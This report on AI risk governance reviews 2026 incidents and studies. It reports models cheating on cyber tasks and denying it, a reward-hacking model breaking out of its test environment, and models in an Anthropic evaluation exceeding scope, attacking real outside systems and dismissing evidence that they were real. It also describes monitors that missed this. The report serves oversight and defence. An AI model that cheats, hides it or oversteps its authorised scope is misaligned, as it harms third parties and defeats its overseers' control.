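Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against it became stricter, but four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. The type of task may matter as well. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An application's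 developer chooses both the task and the instructions, so the developer has to measure how often the model cheats in that application.

Staff could check 300 closed test complaints to see whether the complaints agent had dealt with each one. If they found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the rate on similar complaints was below 1%. They would also need to judge severity, because a percentage of runs counts a skipped report the same as a deleted file. Gray Swan's figure is of little use for the refund chatbot, because the chatbot answers questions and has no score to game, and inventing a policy is a different kind of failure from gaming a score.

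A high rate of cheating may still be a warning about a model in general. Cawley (2026) makes this argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports it. Researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour, but it doesn't establish what rate of cheating should worry a customer.

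### A test environment with an open internet connection

The laboratories' own test environments are also AI applications, each made up of a model, software, network permissions and human supervisors. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which one such application failed, although the company had an organisation-wide framework.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had a live internet connection. A partner company, Irregular, had built the environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between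 the two companies. The models then entered the real systems of three outside organisations. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The danger in this environment came from what the model could reach, so a form that covers only what an application holds would miss it. A quick triage could easily have put the environment in a low tier, because it held no customer data, had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems and was supposed to contain only fictional targets. Anthropic writes that such an environment "may appear to be low-risk" and that the company needs to change how it models these threats. In Khlaaf's terms, the environment needed a safety analysis as well as a security one.

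The test environment also lacked controls that other applications inherit. Anthropic tests models without the cyber safeguards of its released products so that it can measure the models' full ability. This is reasonable, but the test environment then needs stronger controls of its own. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one control, the environment's configuration.

| Control | Before the incidents | Anthropic's new rule for testing partners |
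|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Nobody noticed the open connection | Check the configuration before every evaluation |
| Instructions | Said there was no internet access, and set no limits on where to search | Say what is in scope, and forbid the rest |
| Monitoring | Mostly automated review of a sample of runs afterwards | Monitor every run and stop it if the model goes out of scope |

Reviewing a sample is a weak way to find rare failures. The first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. If a company reviewed a random 1% of those runs, it would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

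The organisation-level work missed the problem too. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A complete inventory of AI applications, including those that partners run, would have given someone a reason to ask about these evaluations.

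In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they recklessly took harmful actions to complete the task. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

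The company also found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

This is a company's assessment of its own product, although the September version is harsher than the July one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. In Anthropic's follow-up simulation of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A team that runs such tests therefore can't rely on a better model instead of a sealed environment.

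Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Such tests need a monitor that can stop them. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the one incident of the original four that involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that could block actions during a run caught this behaviour reliably.

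### Outside reviews

How much an outside reviewer can find depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR's agreement for the test incidents gives investigators broader access, for at least eight weeks, to records of the models' runs and to employees, who may share confidential information.

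A reviewer who sees only a report can judge whether its arguments are coherent, but needs access to the records and the people who run the tests to find a test environment left open to the internet. It also matters who chooses the reviewer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

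## Where risks fall between the two levels

Anthropic had an organisation-wide framework and detailed assessments of its models, and still missed the test environments its partners ran. Ordinary companies can miss risks in similar ways. A finding may never reach anyone with the authority to act on it. Two teams may each assume the other is responsible for a problem, a system may change after its review, and staff may use tools that nobody has assessed. To close such a gap, a company has to work out whether it needs better assessments of its applications, a better framework or something else.

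### Findings that reach nobody who can act

The people who run a system usually see its problems first, but they often can't suspend it, pay for a fix or accept the risk. Executives can do all three but know little about how staff use the system each day. At a bank, for example, the owner of an AI assistant might notice that loan officers have stopped checking its summaries and add a chart about this to the monthly dashboard. The executive who could suspend the assistant sees dozens of charts and doesn't realise that this one needs a decision, so the loan officers keep using the summaries without checking them.

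In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined whether NIST's AI Risk Management Framework helps with this problem. They had the language model GPT-5.5 play employees of a lender. Each prompt included the framework and one option from each row of this table.

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Role | Executive of the whole company; executive of one business line; middle manager; system owner |
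| AI system | A model that scores the risk of a loan; a language-model assistant for the staff who decide on loans |
| Difficult case | A borderline rejection with a weak justification; an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group; staff who rely too much on the AI and have drifted from the intended way of working |

Each of the 24 combinations produced five answers, for a total of 120. Each answer had to address the problem, identify who had the authority to act, connect the response to a risk and state its limits.

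A language model scored the answers in a separate step. An answer had *governance value* if the proposed work would help the organisation to notice, decide or correct something. Producing documents or holding meetings was not enough. To count as *plausible risk reduction*, an answer also needed a concrete way to make harm less likely or less severe. For the loan assistant, a weekly review of the dashboard would meet neither standard. Telling the head of lending that officers copy the assistant's reasons, and asking her to decide whether to allow it, would have governance value. If she then required officers to write their own reasons before seeing the assistant's, the risk would plausibly fall.

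| Role | Answers with governance value |
|---|---|
| Executive of the whole company | 30 of 30 |
| Executive of one business line | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

The simulated system owners failed even though they understood the problem. All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into work suited to that role, and identifying who was responsible for what. The middle managers and system owners often proposed useful monitoring and documentation, but their proposals seldom led to a decision that came back to them as a correction.

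The type of system mattered more for risk reduction than for governance value.

| Result | Scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fully fits the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

A scoring model has thresholds, test results and records of when staff overrule it, so a manager can measure a problem and change a setting. An assistant influences which facts a loan officer notices and how the officer explains a decision, so it is harder to say what a manager should correct. Where the framework did not fully fit the assistant, 19 answers still had governance value, but none of them plausibly reduced risk.

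Results also differed among the three difficult cases. The lending disparity led to governance value in 28 of 40 answers, probably because everyone in a bank recognises a possible discrimination claim. The drift in working habits did so in only 13. For the assistant, the framework fully fitted the system in 16 of the 20 answers about drift, but none of the 20 plausibly reduced risk. The simulated staff saw the problem but did not find a convincing way to correct it.

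Because a language model both played the roles and scored the answers, the experiment tests the framework's logic, not the behaviour of real firms. The result for roles also follows partly from the setup. Governance value depended on a connection to authority, which executives have by definition, and the executives learned of the problem from their prompts, whereas real executives may never hear of it. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge this and add that the simulated staff knew unusually well who did what in their organisation. Real executives and staff could therefore both do worse. The contrast between the two systems is more informative, because nothing in the definition of risk reduction favours a scoring model, but it rests on one language model's answers about two imaginary systems.

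Some practitioners appear to have the same problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, quotes a participant who asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" This one quotation doesn't establish how common the problem is.

Simons and Broniatowski propose that NIST's guidance connect each activity to the decision it improves. The guidance would also name the signal each activity produces, who interprets it, the authority needed to act on it and the possible corrections. The bank could apply this to its assistant.

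| Item | Loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Signal | In 40 of 200 sampled files, the officer copied the assistant's reasons word for word |
| Who interprets it | The manager responsible for lending quality |
| Decision | Whether the assistant may keep drafting reasons for rejections |
| Authority needed | The head of lending |
| Possible corrections | Remove the feature; make officers write their reasons first; accept the risk until a fixed date |

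The assistant's owner already knows what is wrong, so a more thorough assessment would not close this gap. A framework that required a table like this one for every measure a team monitors would help, but no framework can give a system owner the power to stop a system. The bank's leaders have to do that, for example by letting her suspend the assistant for two days while they decide what to do. If she is wrong, the suspension does little harm because they can switch the assistant back on.

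### Joins between teams that nobody owns

Iyer argues that policy frameworks and lists of threats leave out the level where engineering managers work. These managers have to decide who owns an incident, what should trigger an alert and who may restore an earlier version. These decisions are fairly easy with conventional software, because each component has an owner and each change leaves a record. But when an AI agent does something harmful, the cause may lie in the model, the prompt, a tool or a manager's approval, and different people may be responsible for each.

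Her most original category covers failures that occur when one team's AI produces uncertain outputs and another team's software treats them as certain. Suppose the airline's fraud team runs a model that scores each refund claim from 0 to 1, and the payments team's software blocks every claim above 0.6. Honest claims score 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the software blocks practically none of them. The fraud team then updates its model, and the standard deviation rises to 0.15 while the average stays at 0.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the software now blocks about 2.3% of honest claims.

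No alarm goes off, because the fraud team sees the usual average score and the payments team receives valid numbers in the same format as before. When customers complain, each team can show that its own system works as designed. After the fraud team restores the old model, the payments team still has to find and pay the claims that its software blocked.

Iyer scores such failures from 0 to 2 on each of three questions: whether a team can detect the failure, whether someone can contain it, and whether it has a clear owner. A change like the fraud team's scores 1 out of 6, and gets that point only because someone can eventually restore the old model. She then compares conventional teams, which write ordinary software, with hybrid teams, which add some AI to it, and "AI-native" teams, which run agents that act without approval for each action.

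| Type of team | Failures considered | Failures scoring 2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 9 | 0 |
| AI-native | 15 | 5 |

She derived these results from her own definitions and did not observe any teams. She assumed that AI-native teams have no named owner for three things: the behaviour of the tools an agent calls, the agent's chain of actions, and the connection with other teams. When she gave the AI-native teams those owners and changed nothing else, all five low scores disappeared. She also left out failures that a conventional team cannot have, such as an agent exceeding its authority. This is reasonable, but counting them would have given the conventional teams the most low scores.

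Iyer acknowledges these choices and writes that the assumption about missing owners is the one that needs evidence. She offers a panel of three senior engineering managers, who recognised the item in 90 of 94 ratings, and one public incident for each category of failure. The panel suggests that her categories make sense to practitioners, but it is too small to show how most companies assign ownership.

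Iyer's example of a failure where teams meet is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that recovered supposed overpayments of benefits. She writes that the scheme averaged people's income over time and treated the average as what they had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income while she is out of work, but the calculation makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 each fortnight. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people, and later settled a court case for A$112 million.

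Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, as Iyer acknowledges. It is still a useful example because the system treated an estimate as fact once it passed from one part to another. Separate checks of the averaging and the debt notices would have missed this, since the arithmetic was correct and the notices matched the figures. An application assessment that covered the whole path, from income data to debt notice, could have exposed the error with a single test case like that of the woman above. Iyer's classification does not settle whether anyone would then have stopped the scheme.

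The Air Canada case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Iyer classifies as a failure of ownership, is weaker evidence for this gap. Air Canada disowned the chatbot only after it had invented the refund policy. A named owner might have settled the dispute sooner but still not prevented the false answer. Testing the chatbot's answers against the published policy would have been more likely to prevent it. An owner matters more afterwards, when someone should correct the chatbot, find other customers who received the same answer and compensate them.

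As a remedy, Iyer suggests a minimum set of owners, alerts and powers. In simplified form it looks like this.

| What needs an owner | Who owns it | What alerts the owner | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that an agent calls | One person per tool or group of tools | The tool does something it was not declared to do | Disable the tool or fix its version |
| An agent's chain of actions | The owner of the agent | An action outside the agent's declared scope | Stop the run |
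| The join between two teams | Someone both teams have named | A change in the spread of the outputs | Restore the earlier version and correct decisions already made |
| The model version | The owner of the model | A fall in quality | Return to an earlier version after checking who relies on it |
| Unannounced changes | One person who watches for them | A detector for changes to models, prompts and tools | Block further use until someone has checked the change |

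This gap needs an organisation-wide rule, because neither the fraud team nor the payments team can appoint someone with authority over the other. The airline could forbid any application from using another's output until both teams have named someone responsible for the connection. The rule would not ensure that this person has time to do the work. Iyer also wants software that receives another application's output to allow for uncertainty, for instance by sending borderline scores to a person. Two of her three managers wanted this too but did not expect it to happen.

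### Changes between reviews

A review covers a system as it was on one day. Suppose the airline reviews its refund chatbot every January. In March, the supplier replaces the model. In May, a developer gives the chatbot a tool that issues travel vouchers. In July, someone edits the chatbot's instructions to make it sound more helpful, and it starts promising exceptions to the refund rules. Each change looks minor, but by August nobody has assessed the chatbot that customers are using.

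Supplier updates are the hardest of these changes to notice because the airline's own code stays the same. Iyer cites a study that measured changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when OpenAI was not transparent about its updates.

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and collected practitioners' views on such problems at three workshops in April and May 2025. The participants included model developers, companies that use AI, outside evaluators and staff of federal agencies. One participant described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors", since someone has to check that each new feature complies with policy and can be monitored before anyone uses it. Others did not know how to tell when a model had become stale. They wanted an agreed performance baseline, and thresholds that would trigger a review when a model departed from it.

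Monitoring is difficult even for an organisation that wants to do it. To calculate an error rate, a team needs the correct answers, but in live use these often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never become available. Different parts of a system may keep separate logs. Reading customers' conversations can invade their privacy, and human reviewers are expensive. Some participants pointed out that nobody had decided how to respond to problems found through monitoring.

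The workshops produced mainly questions about when to reassess a system. Participants asked how often to do it and whether "continuous" monitoring had to be continuous, and the literature also raises the question of which events should trigger a new evaluation. Rao and colleagues document these problems without prescribing remedies, and in March 2026 NIST was still considering how best to support monitoring. Their report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often a change between reviews causes harm. Because the workshops took place in spring 2025, it may also understate the problems that agents cause.

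The airline can catch many supplier updates by writing 500 refund questions with known answers and testing the chatbot on them every night. Suppose the chatbot answered 2% of the questions wrongly when the airline approved it, and the airline sets an alarm for 20 or more wrong answers in a night. If errors are independent and nothing has changed, a false alarm will occur about once in 320 nights. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the alarm will go off on the first night about 87% of the time. The test cannot detect errors on subjects the questions leave out, so staff should regularly replace some questions with ones customers have recently asked.

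Changes to the chatbot's tools and prompts are easier to control because the airline's own developers make them. The airline's release software can block any such change until someone has updated the threat model and rerun the tests.

People also change how they behave as they use an AI system, and workshop participants asked how to document this "interpretive drift". Call-centre staff might check every refund the chatbot promises in January and hardly any by June, after months in which it was nearly always right. Software logs would show approvals in both months, whether or not staff had checked the refunds. To find out whether staff still check, the airline could slip 20 false promises into their work each month and count how many they catch. If the number falls from 18 to 9, the human review that the January assessment relied on has become much weaker.

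The airline lacks a reliable way to notice significant changes after an assessment. The January review, however thorough, could not have tested the model that arrived in March. A stricter framework would add little, since ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's rules already call for new assessments after significant changes. The chatbot's team can help the airline notice changes by listing, in the threat model, every change that would make the assessment out of date and how the team would find out about each one.

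### Tools that nobody assesses

An employee can start using a new chatbot in minutes, while an organisation may need months to write a policy about it. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, call this "speed asymmetry". Their example is a 2023 notice in which the UK's Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to enter sensitive data into generative AI tools. By then, many were already using them to draft policies and letters.

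*Shadow AI* is a common term for AI tools that staff use without their organisation's knowledge. Salahuddin and colleagues argue that it persists in public bodies partly because no department is responsible for it. IT, security, legal and purchasing each have defined duties, but none of these covers an employee who pastes a citizen's letter into an AI website.

They rated how well each of five frameworks covers each of ten causes of failure, using full, partial or none. The frameworks were the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and COBIT, ISACA's framework for governing IT. The table shows five of the ten causes.

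| Cause of failure | Cybersecurity Framework | ISO/IEC 27001 | COBIT | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved AI use | None | None | None | None | None |
| No department responsible for staff's use of AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| No purchasing policy for AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Exposure through suppliers | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
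| Data sent to other countries | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, and some of their reasoning is wrong. They say the AI RMF has an "Explain function", which it does not. They also say ISO/IEC 42001 does not apply to a ministry whose staff use consumer AI, but the standard covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. A rating of "none" for the AI RMF also seems harsh, since the framework calls for an inventory of AI systems. Their main point is still plausible, because an organisation can keep an inventory without any method for finding the tools that staff leave out of it.

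Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools, 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms, and 52% had received no training in AI safety. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites an IBM study of data breaches at 602 organisations. The share of breached organisations with incidents involving unapproved AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year.

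The 43% does not show that unapproved tools caused the breaches. If four in five workers use such tools, almost every large organisation has some, whether or not it has suffered a breach. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi are also unreliable on the surveys they cite, because they give 47.1% first as the share of AI agents that organisations actively monitor and later as the share that organisations do not actively monitor.

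Salahuddin and colleagues recommend that public bodies detect unapproved tools, keep a register of approved ones, give staff a way to report what they use, and make someone responsible for all of this. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose software that would look for signs of AI use in network traffic, browser extensions and connected accounts, and add whatever it finds to the inventory. They have not tested the design in practice.

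Detection software works best on an employer's own network and devices. Rao and colleagues note that staff may use AI through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool, and a workshop participant said personal devices add to the difficulty. If one of the airline's recruiters photographs a CV with her own phone and asks a chatbot to judge it, no record appears on the airline's systems. The airline can give her less reason to do this by offering a good approved tool and deciding quickly on requests for new ones. It can also ask staff which tools they use and why, then approve, replace or forbid each one.

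An application assessment cannot close this gap, because nobody can assess a tool they don't know about. A better framework could close much of it by requiring a regular search for unapproved tools and a quick way to get them approved. Neither is enough for tools on personal phones, where the airline depends on what its staff are willing to tell it.

### The Binance theft

Attackers can also use a company's own AI tools against it. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. They then took the money through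 another engineer's computer. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports that Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected to the affected engineers.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps included a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and he said none of them required an AI model. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so he benefits from concern about fake interviews, but his observation about the AI tool does not depend on that.

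The theft is an example of why a threat model should include an attacker who has already taken over an employee's account. It is not evidence about unapproved AI, because the published accounts do not establish whether Binance had assessed or approved the tool. As with Anthropic's test environments, a triage form should record what the tool can reach, in this case when someone uses it with a stolen login. Otherwise a coding assistant that only the airline's developers use might end up in the lowest risk tier.

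A better assessment of Binance's tool might have removed one step of the attack, but the hackers might have found another route to the same computers. The overly broad permission was an ordinary access problem, which general security frameworks already cover through the rule of least privilege. The case therefore supports enforcing existing organisation-wide controls more than writing a new framework for AI.

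Segal's other suggestions are easy to adopt. Engineers should run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Companies should also promise in advance not to punish an employee who ran something harmful while looking for another job, because that employee otherwise has a strong reason to stay silent. The recruiter who put a CV into a chatbot on her own phone has a similar reason to hide what she did. The airline is more likely to learn about the tool in time to limit the damage if it makes her the same promise.
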